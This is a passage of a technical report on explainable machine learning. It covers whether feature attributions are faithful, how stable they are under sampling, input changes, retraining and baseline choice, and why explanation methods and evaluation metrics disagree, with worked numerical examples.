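An explanation can be faithful to a model and still give a false impression of the subject. Suppose one microphone records speech and engine noise, and a second records only the same engine noise. A model that estimates the loudness of the speech can subtract the second signal from the first:

$$f = x_1 - x_2$$

If the speech level is 1 and the engine level is 2, the microphones record 3 and 2, and the model correctly returns 1. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are +3 and −2. The second microphone gets a large attribution, although its signal is unrelated to the speech. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

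Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that suppressors should not count as important, since they have no statistical association with the target. This makes sense for a doctor who wants to know which measurements are signs of a disease, and who would be wrong to treat an explanation of the model as evidence about the world. But the model uses the second microphone, and deleting its signal would change the output from 1 to 3, so an explanation that gave it zero importance would be unfaithful to the model.

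Conversely, an explanation can credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $(1,1)$, the output is 0.5 above average. Interventional Shapley values set features independently, so they assign 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Conditional Shapley values use the fact that $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so they assign 0.25 to each feature.

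Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional version. Some recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes because using the conditional one confuses association with causation. Others prefer the conditional version for managing risk because the interventional one runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$. The interventional version gives the answer that is faithful to this model. But choosing between the versions cannot settle the dispute over irrelevant features, because both give the same answer when features are independent, as in the example from Létoffé and colleagues.

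Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that disputes like these persist because researchers neglect the correct answer they should be looking for, the system's causal model. A causal model specifies what influences what, so it predicts the effect of changing a variable. Karimi distinguishes questions about the data, the model and individual decisions. In the microphone example, a causal model would show that altering the second signal changes the estimate but not the speech, which is why the same attribution can be right about the model and wrong about the world.

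Karimi also proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all these questions, provided that, among other things, no hidden variable influences several of the others. But he defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the result follows almost directly from the definition. In practice, that model is hard to find. A neural network's owner, at least, can inspect its calculations, but the causes of a disease or a loan default are usually uncertain.

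### Testing explanations without labels

Deletion tests need no labels, so they work for anomaly scores, representations and many clusterings. For the shop's customer in cluster B, wine contributed 875 to the margin of 815 and nappies −60. We can test this by setting her wine spending to £27.50, halfway between the two centres, which lowers the margin to −60 and moves her to cluster A. Setting her nappy spending to the halfway point of £7 instead raises the margin to 875, so both changes match the attributions exactly.

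If the clustering algorithm cannot assign new points to clusters and a classifier is used instead, a deletion test checks only whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier.

For unsupervised models, ROAR needs a substitute for accuracy, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. With clustering, retraining may also produce different groups, so asking why a customer is in cluster B may no longer make sense.

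Researchers cannot check an explanation against a known correct answer using unlabelled data alone. For example, the comparison of anomaly detectors by their explanations relied on maps of the defective pixels, which are a kind of label. Researchers can plant patterns in artificial data, but a method that succeeds there may still fail on real data. The usual objection to suppressors, that they are unrelated to the target, also has no direct equivalent in clustering, because a clustering has no target.

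An explanation that passes a test can also become outdated. Stefanowski warns that explanation methods designed for fixed data and models can mislead when both keep changing. If a shop recalculates its clusters every month, an explanation tested in January may not fit February's clusters. Counterfactuals are the easiest to recheck if the algorithm can assign new points to clusters, because the shop only has to run the current model on a customer's altered data and see whether she still changes clusters.

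## Why do explanations change when they should not, and what makes them more stable?

When a shop recalculates its clusters, their explanations should change too. But an explanation can also change because the explanation method samples at random, the input changes slightly, the model is retrained to the same accuracy, or the baseline is different. Each cause needs its own test, because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

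### Random samples

LIME and approximate Shapley values depend on a random selection of altered inputs, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. A user can measure this variation by repeating the explanation many times with everything else fixed. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on a breast tumour classifier's prediction for one tumour. Each run used 1,000 altered inputs and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently.

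A small calculation shows how easily rankings change. Suppose two features have true attributions of 0.30 and 0.25, and 100 samples estimate each with a standard error of 0.10. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the probability that the weaker feature comes out ahead is

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.30-0.25}{\sqrt{0.10^2+0.10^2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.35) \approx 0.36$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The order is wrong in about 36% of runs, and two runs disagree about 46% of the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so 10,000 samples reduce it to 0.01. The order is then wrong in about one run in 5,000.

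The errors in different features' estimated values are often not independent. For $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a random order of the features gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ either 2 and 1 or 3 and 0. The two values always sum to 3, so any overestimate for $x_1$ is an equal underestimate for $x_2$. With 100 random orders, each value has a standard error of 0.05, but the standard error of their difference is 0.10, compared with 0.07 if the errors were independent.

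### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the input. For an explanation $\phi$, they estimate the local Lipschitz ratio

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

where $x'$ is any input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Take $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and the inputs $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$. The output is 1.01 for both, but the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first and $(0, 1)$ at the second, so the ratio for this pair is 100. The Shapley values with a baseline of zero are 0.51 and 0.50 at the first input and 0.50 and 0.51 at the second, which gives a ratio of 1. A related measure described by Sarpong and Commey, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attributions within a given radius, without the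 division.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked completely different. They had searched for the alteration that had the worst effect, which random noise would rarely produce. But random noise on a handwritten digit also changed the explanations, some of them dramatically.

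Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that methods based on altered inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient methods. Some of this could be sampling noise. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.1, two inputs that are 0.01 apart can have a ratio of explanation change to input change of 10, even if the underlying explanation is constant. Doubling all attributions also doubles this ratio, so a fair comparison needs attributions on the same scale. The estimate of the largest ratio may also be too low, because no search can try every nearby input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

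### Retrained models

Two equally accurate models can use different features. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always identical, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ make the same predictions, but the explanation for the first attributes them entirely to $x_1$ and the explanation for the second entirely to $x_2$. When a bank retrains its model, the explanations may therefore change even though the decisions do not.

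In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested how stable feature rankings are on tabular data from many fields. They randomly split each data set into training and test data 100 times, retrained the models each time and compared the rankings. The rankings were generally less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings. No method was the most stable on every data set. On one genetic data set, shuffling each feature in a random forest gave rankings with an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method stayed below 0.3.

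The researchers summed local attributions over all training cases, so their results concern global importance. Each run also used different training data, so the results combine the effects of the data and of chance in training. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers can keep the data fixed and change only the seed, as in the tests of sparse autoencoders.

Changes of this kind are not necessarily errors, since the explanations of the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both faithful.

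### Baselines and neighbourhoods

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a credit score rises by one point for every £1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns £30,000, income contributes +5 points if the baseline is the average applicant, who earns £25,000. If the baseline is the average approved applicant, who earns £40,000, income contributes −10 points. The remedy is to choose the baseline that fits the question and report it. A user can also repeat the explanation with several reasonable baselines and give the range, which shows how much the attribution depends on the choice.

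Background data can also add sampling noise. If SHAP estimates the average from 100 random applicants, and incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000, income's contribution has a standard error of one point. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite Kindermans and colleagues, who found that most saliency methods are very sensitive to the choice of reference point.

LIME has a similar setting, the width of the neighbourhood in which it fits its linear model. For example, suppose LIME is explaining, at the input 1, a function that equals $3x$ up to 0.5 and $2 - x$ after that. A fit to inputs just around 1 has a slope of −1, but a fit to inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a slope of +1. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) write in *BayLIME* that there is no effective way to find the best width. Users try several widths and see which explanation makes sense, so they may choose the one they expected.

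### Does stability belong to the model or the method?

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that a claim about stability means little unless it names the attribution method. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, training only the final layer for the first ten rounds and all layers for the next ten. They then compared heatmaps from rounds 8 and 19, using 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly in both rounds.

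They made the heatmaps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two methods that use gradients at a late layer of the network. Their main measure is the area highlighted in both rounds divided by the area highlighted in either (IoU). They also calculated the correlation between the full heatmaps:

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
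| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by IoU, the most stable network is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. All three networks had an AUROC above 99% after training, so their accuracy did not indicate which was most stable.

The reversal is weaker than it looks. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, and the leading network changes for only one of the five classes, pneumonia. Tuberculosis makes up 4% of the test images but 53% of the weighted score. If all five classes counted equally, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM would shrink from 0.078 to 0.032, though the order would still reverse. In the paper's paired test, the LayerCAM gap between the two networks whose order reverses is only a tenth of a standard deviation, which Elangovan and Ting class as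 negligible. They also report InceptionV3's drop between methods as 1.47 standard deviations in the main text but 0.73 in the appendix.

The paper reports no repeated training runs, so an InceptionV3 trained with a different seed might have scored differently. The networks also changed between rounds 8 and 19, and if a network reaches the same correct answer in a new way, a faithful heatmap should change. The experiment therefore measures how much the explanations changed, but not how much of that change was unwarranted.

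The argument leaves out that ResNet50V2 has the highest correlation with both methods, although it has the lowest IoU. This may be because broad heatmaps overlap easily. Two random regions that each cover 80% of an image overlap on average in 64% of it, for an IoU of about 0.67. Stability therefore depends on the measure as well as on the model and the method.

The general claim is still right. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ proves it, since its gradient has a ratio of 100 and its Shapley values have a ratio of 1 for the same two inputs. Elangovan and Ting recommend testing stability with at least two methods and naming the method in applications to medical regulators. Naming the method takes almost no effort, and the recommendation to do so does not depend on whether the ranking of their three networks is correct.

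### More samples

The simplest remedy for sampling noise is to take more samples, but the user has to know how many. *S-LIME* offers a test for this. LIME commonly selects features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with what is still unexplained. S-LIME checks whether the leading feature would probably stay ahead of the runner-up in a fresh run. If not, it increases the number of samples from $n$ to

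$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

$Z_p$ is the current lead in standard errors, and $Z_\alpha$ is the lead needed to keep the risk of a swap below $\alpha$.

The attributions of 0.30 and 0.25 differ by 0.05. Because both the current run and the fresh one contain noise, the relevant standard error is 0.20, so this lead is only 0.25 standard errors. For a 5% risk, the rule requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors, so the user needs about $100 \times (1.645/0.25)^2 \approx 4{,}330$ samples. Half the lead would require four times as many. If two features are equally important, no number of samples is enough, so S-LIME limits how many it draws.

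Zhou and colleagues repeated both methods 20 times on the tumour and on patients whose risk of sepsis a neural network had predicted from 600 inputs. The table shows the average number of features that two runs shared, divided by the number that appeared in either:

| Features compared | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis patient, LIME | Sepsis patient, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
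| First three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| First five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

S-LIME was far more stable than LIME, but it could use up to 10,000 samples for the tumour and 100,000 for the patient, while LIME used 1,000. Much of the gain probably comes from the larger samples, and the test itself tells the user when to stop sampling. More samples would not help if a linear model with a few features is a poor description of the sepsis network, as Zhou and colleagues warn it may be.

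Mathematical guarantees are little help in choosing a sample size. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's explanations stabilize as the number of samples increases, but the number it guarantees to be sufficient grows with the seventh power of the number of image patches. In *GLIME* (2023), the guaranteed number grows exponentially with the number of features. LIME may stabilize with far fewer samples than either guarantee requires.

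A user could also fix the random seed, which makes every run identical without extra computation. But if the fixed samples put the two features in the wrong order, every run will repeat the mistake. Zhou and colleagues describe a better-founded alternative that replaces the random samples with existing training data. It always gives the same answer, but it requires access to those data and enough cases near the one being explained.

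### Prior knowledge

BayLIME reduces the noise without running the model more often. It combines LIME's new estimate with a prior, which is an estimate from another source, such as earlier explanations of similar cases or a gradient method. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted average:

$$\text{result} = \frac{m}{m+n}\,\text{prior} + \frac{n}{m+n}\,\text{new estimate}$$

Here $n$ is the number of new samples and $m$ is the number of samples the prior is equivalent to. With $n = 100$ and $m = 300$, the new estimate has a weight of a quarter, so its standard error of 0.10 becomes 0.025 in the result.

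A bad prior can make the method more stable but less accurate. For example, if the two features with true attributions of 0.30 and 0.25 have priors of 0.20 and 0.30, the results average 0.225 and 0.2875, and the order is wrong in about 96% of runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

In tests that repeated explanations 200 times, BayLIME with an informative prior gave more consistent rankings than LIME when there were few samples. Without an informative prior, it was no better than LIME. An informative prior also made the explanations less sensitive to the neighbourhood width.

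A further test suggests that even a poor prior can help. The test used image networks with a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes the network misclassify an image. The prior came from a detection tool that located the pattern badly, with an IoU of 0 for one kind of backdoor and 0.150 for another. BayLIME still raised LIME's IoU from 0.385 to 0.406 and from 0.599 to 0.637. The gains were small, and the user has to obtain the prior and decide how much to trust it.

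### Smoothing the explanation or the model

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, make gradient maps less noisy by averaging them over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. In the experiments, noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps. The method therefore needs about 50 gradient calculations instead of one.

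Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye and did not measure any gain in stability. Across 200 images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. But they accept that the scattered pixels SmoothGrad removes might matter to the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the same technique and still describes whether those pixels matter as an open question.

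*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) later proved that smoothing limits how fast an explanation can change as the input changes, and that doubling the noise halves this limit. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with noise of 0.1, the explanation at $(1.01, 1)$ becomes about $(0.53, 0.47)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The ratio for the earlier pair of inputs falls from 100 to 5.6.

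Researchers have reached different conclusions about what smoothing does to faithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that it can improve stability and faithfulness together under certain assumptions, while *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites work in which smoothing drastically reduced faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey place the conflict between faithfulness at one point and faithfulness across its neighbourhood. The example shows the difference. The table compares the real change in the output at $(1.01, 1)$ with the change that each explanation predicts:

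| Change in the input | Real change | Gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ up by 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.053 |
| $x_1$ down by 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.053 |
| $x_2$ up by 0.1 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.047 |
| $x_2$ down by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.047 |

The mean squared error is 0.0041 for the gradient and 0.0020 for the smoothed version. But if the features change by only 0.005, the gradient is exactly right and the smoothed version is wrong every time. A user who smooths an explanation should therefore say how large a neighbourhood it describes.

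Developers can also train the model to have smoother gradients. Smilkov and colleagues got cleaner maps by adding noise to the training images, and the cleanest by also using SmoothGrad. They also suggest penalising large slopes during training. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports that adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the model, made gradient explanations both more stable and more faithful. These methods require a new training run and produce a different model, so they cannot help explain a decision an existing model has already made.

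### Averaging models and reporting uncertainty

Averaging explanations over several retrained models reduces the effect of chance in training. If an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.20 between training runs, its average over ten models should have a standard error of about 0.06 (0.20/√10), but this requires ten training runs.

With the models $x_1$ and $x_2$, the average explanation gives half the credit to each feature. This is correct for a model that averages their predictions, but wrong for either model alone. If a bank used only the first model to refuse a loan, it would be false to tell the applicant that $x_2$ mattered. A bank that wants the more stable explanation should also use the combined model to make its decisions. The average explanation may be more useful than any single one to a researcher who wants to know which features are informative.

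Confidence intervals show how far to trust an explanation without changing it. With 100 samples, the two attributions have 95% intervals of roughly 0.10 to 0.50 and 0.05 to 0.45, so a reader can see that their order is uncertain. With 10,000 samples, the intervals narrow to 0.28 to 0.32 and 0.23 to 0.27. Calculating the intervals needs almost no extra computation, because the same samples provide the standard error. Zhao and colleagues describe a method by Slack and colleagues that uses such intervals to decide how many samples to take.

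An interval covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation. If sampling gives a standard deviation of 0.10 with 100 samples and retraining adds one of 0.20, the total is $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.22$. Taking 10,000 samples lowers the total only to about 0.20, so an interval based on sampling alone would be misleadingly narrow for predicting the explanation of the next retrained model.

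### When the clusters change

Before explaining a clustering, researchers have to check whether the groups are stable. Gan and colleagues repeatedly clustered random subsets of the data and compared the groups using the adjusted Rand index, which ignores how the clusters are numbered. K-means with carefully spread starting centres and one form of spectral clustering were the most consistent on average. Different algorithms agreed only moderately, with an index of around 0.5 for most pairs.

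The researchers report that clusterings were much more stable than feature rankings. But they measured the stability of rankings by the overlap between them, and an overlap of 0.7 does not mean the same as an adjusted Rand index of 0.7. They also treated the clusters themselves as the interpretation and did not test explanations of why a point belongs to its cluster.

Such a test has to match the clusters between runs, because their numbers are arbitrary. Suppose a shop clusters 100 customers twice:

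| | Second run, cluster 1 | Second run, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, cluster 1 | 5 | 55 |
| First run, cluster 2 | 38 | 2 |

If each cluster is matched with the one that shares the most members, cluster 1 pairs with cluster 2, and cluster 2 with cluster 1. After this matching, 93 customers are in the same group and seven have moved, so the explanations for those seven should change.

Without the matching, even a stable explanation can seem to reverse. In the shop's earlier clustering, a customer who spent £10 on nappies and £40 on wine belonged to the cluster of wine buyers, with contributions of −60 from nappies and +875 from wine. If a second run moves that cluster's centre to £3 on nappies and £42 on wine, and the other's to £11 and £12, the contributions become −48 and +780, a modest change that correctly reflects the new centres. But if the second run also swaps the clusters'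 numbers and someone explains the cluster that now has the old number, the contributions become +48 and −780.

Sometimes no good match exists, for example when one run splits a group that another run keeps whole. The shop should then report that the clustering is unstable instead of blaming the explanation.

### Stable but useless explanations

A method that gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model and the input, is perfectly stable. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* points out that minimising sensitivity alone leads to such an explanation. Gan and colleagues similarly found groups in breast cancer data that were moderately stable but unrelated to the known classes.

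Stability cannot be the only goal, but a useful explanation can still be stable. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, a constant explanation of $(0.5, 0.5)$ predicts changes in the output near $(1.01, 1)$ about as well as the smoothed gradient. At $(3, 1)$, however, small changes in $x_2$ do not affect the output. The smoothed gradient there assigns almost all the credit to $x_1$, while the constant explanation still assigns half to $x_2$. Testing faithfulness at several different inputs reveals this error, so researchers should report the result of such a test alongside any measure of stability.

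An explanation should also change abruptly where the model's behaviour does. If a bank approves everyone who earns at least £30,000 and checks the savings of everyone else, savings matter for an applicant who earns £29,999 but not for one who earns £30,001. Smoothing the explanations would hide this rule.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging an image classifier needs to know about every influence, including background noise that affects only some images. Someone who wants to understand the subject should focus on features the model uses consistently, and for this purpose, they say, the explanation may need to be more stable than the model. That is reasonable for finding general patterns, but the applicant with £29,999 needs the explanation of her own case, even if it differs greatly from her neighbour's.

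## Why do explanation methods disagree, and how can they be compared fairly?

Two explanation methods can each be stable and still explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for which they interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

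All but one of the interviewees thought that attribution values from different methods could not be compared directly, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of an output. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their attributions. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons.

Suppose one method explains a loan decision by income (+0.5), debt (−0.3) and savings (+0.2), and another by income (+4), savings (+3) and debt (+1). The measures then give:

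| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both methods name | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Top features with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |

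The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement.

On COMPAS, a table that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a table that describes loan applicants by 20 features. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001. Because the two pairs scored different units, these figures do not show which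 pair agrees more.

Some of the other figures are also hard to interpret. The researchers compared the top five of the seven COMPAS features. Any two sets of five share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and it would average 0.71 for two random rankings. Rank agreement, by contrast, can be very low even when two rankings are similar. If a second method puts one new word at the top and otherwise keeps the first method's order, four of the top five words are the same but none is in the same position, so rank agreement is zero.

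### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of COMPAS explanations each. When a disagreement involved Kernel SHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. They chose gradient × input only 7.0% of the time.

The most common reason participants gave, at 33%, was that one method had the better theory or the more recent paper. Another 32% of the reasons were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

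Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm; five had no way to decide; and two used a metric such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% either used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 people. It is weak evidence about the profession, but it is consistent with the choices people made in the experiment.

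### Different answers to different questions

Some of these disagreements are not conflicts. Across the models trained on COMPAS, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This happened even for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

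For logistic regression, a gradient ranks the features by their weights alone, while gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero rank them by weight times value. For the weighted sum $2x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(10, 0.1)$, the slopes are 2 and 3, which puts $x_2$ first, but the contributions are 20 and 0.3, which puts $x_1$ first. Both rankings are correct, because the slopes measure the effect of a small change in each feature and the contributions measure how much of the sum each feature accounts for.

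Even two versions of the same method can answer different questions, as interventional and conditional Shapley values do. Let $f = x_1$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and both average zero. The interventional version breaks this correlation and the conditional version respects it, so at $(1,1)$ they work with different expected outputs:

| Known features | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation respected |
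|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **1 and 0** | **0.5 and 0.5** |

An engineer who wants to know which input the model uses needs the first answer, because disconnecting $x_2$ would not change the output. Someone who wants to know how much each feature reveals about the output needs the second, because either feature alone is enough to predict it. Further experiments on the model could not show that one answer is right and the other wrong.

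Two explanations contradict each other only if they predict different results for the same run of the model. One interviewee saw bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and called this a clear disagreement. But changing the baseline can reverse a feature's sign without either explanation being wrong, as it did for income in the credit score example. Krishna and colleagues did not separate such cases from real errors, so their figures measure how often explanations differ, not how often one is wrong.

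### How researchers test their own methods

Nauta and colleagues looked at how researchers evaluate explanation methods when they first publish them. Their search returned 606 papers. After removing workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, they had 494, of which 361 introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. The following figures cover the 312 papers that introduced one:

| Evaluation | Share of papers |
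|---|---|
| Only anecdotal evidence, such as selected examples | 33% |
| Quantitative tests | 58% |
| A study with users | 22% |

Papers can have both quantitative tests and a user study. Only 23% of the user studies, about 16 papers, involved experts in the subject. Quantitative testing became slightly more common over the years, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

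The reviewers also listed twelve properties that a good explanation may have:

| Group | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true to the model |
| | Completeness | It covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | It shows why this output occurred and not another |
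| | Covariate complexity | Its features are ones people can understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| | Composition | Its format and structure are clear |
| | Confidence | It states how certain it is |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs |
| | Coherence | It fits what people already know |
| | Controllability | Users can correct or interact with it |

This report uses "faithfulness" for correctness, and consistency and continuity are both forms of stability. Completeness here does not mean that attributions add up to the output. The reviewers left out computing time because it does not directly affect an explanation's quality.

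Most papers with quantitative tests covered only one or two of the twelve properties. Of the 73 papers that tested exactly one, many tested coherence, meaning whether an explanation is plausible. Two papers can therefore both claim that their methods work well after measuring different properties.

### Test suites and their conflicting rankings

Shared test suites are meant to make such claims comparable. Quantus, a toolkit that Hedström, Weber and colleagues published in 2023, provides ready-made metrics for evaluating explanations of neural networks. OpenXAI combines metrics with data sets and trained models, so researchers can test their methods under the same conditions.

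A suite still needs metrics that measure what they are supposed to. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 metrics. It also cites several studies that found many common metrics unreliable.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest comparison described here. LATEC applies 17 methods to image, 3D scan and point cloud models and scores them with 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six stability and three simplicity. For each method, the researchers tested whether its ranks under different metrics varied less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks varied less than random in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for gradient × input and three other methods.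 The test can easily miss real agreement when it covers only three or six metrics, so the ranks in the remaining cases are not necessarily random. Still, a researcher who evaluates gradient × input with a single metric could get a good or bad result by luck.

Metrics can also be misleading when they agree. LATEC's three simplicity metrics almost always agreed, but they rated methods that highlight compact regions as more complex than methods that highlight scattered pixels, which Klein and colleagues consider backwards. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so they would rate 60 scattered pixels as simpler than a solid block of 100, although most people would find the block easier to read.

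Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods on each, and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) similarly combines rankings from different data sets, models and tests. This reduces the influence of any one choice, but it also gives more votes to whatever researchers have measured most often. Suppose three of four metrics are variants of the same deletion test:

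| Method | Three deletion tests | Other metric | Average over four metrics | Average with deletion tests counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st, 1st, 1st | 3rd | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| B | 2nd, 2nd, 2nd | 1st | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| C | 3rd, 3rd, 3rd | 2nd | 2.75 | 2.50 |

Method A wins if every metric counts equally, but method B wins if the deletion tests count as a single metric. This problem can arise in practice. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 metrics and found that some gave highly correlated results. It also scored three dummy methods, such as random maps, and used them to expose the limits of the metrics' rankings. This check is easy to add to any comparison, and it can reveal metrics that rank a random map above serious methods, a result that would need explaining.

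Rankings may not carry over to new data either. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) found that most metrics ranked methods inconsistently and that no metric was best on every data set. It recommends starting each new use with a pilot study that applies many metrics to a few images, then comparing the best methods more closely.

The same problem occurs with language models. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares methods that trace an answer to parts of the text the model was given. One metric removes the top-ranked parts and measures the effect on the answer. This metric can show a large gap between two methods or none, depending on how many parts are removed. On one set of questions, TracLLM scored 14.3 and ContextCite 34.1 with one part removed, but both scored 54.0 with five removed.

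Miró-Nicolau and colleagues try to avoid these conflicts by creating data for which they can calculate the correct answer. They extend an earlier test that used artificial pictures of birds. Because the birds consist of separate parts, researchers can remove a wing without leaving a black hole in the picture. The importance of part $S_j$ is the resulting change in the output:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

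The new version covers black-and-white images, tables and time series, and the researchers report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. However, the formula also determines which question an explanation must answer. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, it sets the "correct" importance of both features to zero, so the Shapley values of 0.5 each would fail the test, although they correctly answer a different question. The test is fair for methods that claim to measure the effect of removing one part. *XAI-Units* (2025) also uses unit tests, which each check one behaviour, instead of general scores.

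None of these comparisons covers unsupervised models. LATEC uses classifiers, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly limit their framework to classification. A benchmark for clustering would have to supply the finished clusters along with the data, or the methods might explain different groups. It would also have to specify the question the explanations should answer, such as why a customer is in cluster B and not in A. Many existing deletion tests would need little change for anomaly detectors, which already return a score.

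### Agreement as a reason for trust

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose that people should trust an explanation more if different methods produce it. They take the idea from the philosophy of science, where a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all lead to it.

Agreement between two explanation methods can make it more likely that both are right, depending on how independent their errors are. Suppose a model has ten features, and each method identifies the most important one 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features, both methods are right in 49% of cases and name the same wrong feature in only 1%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. But if the second method always repeats the first one's errors, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree.

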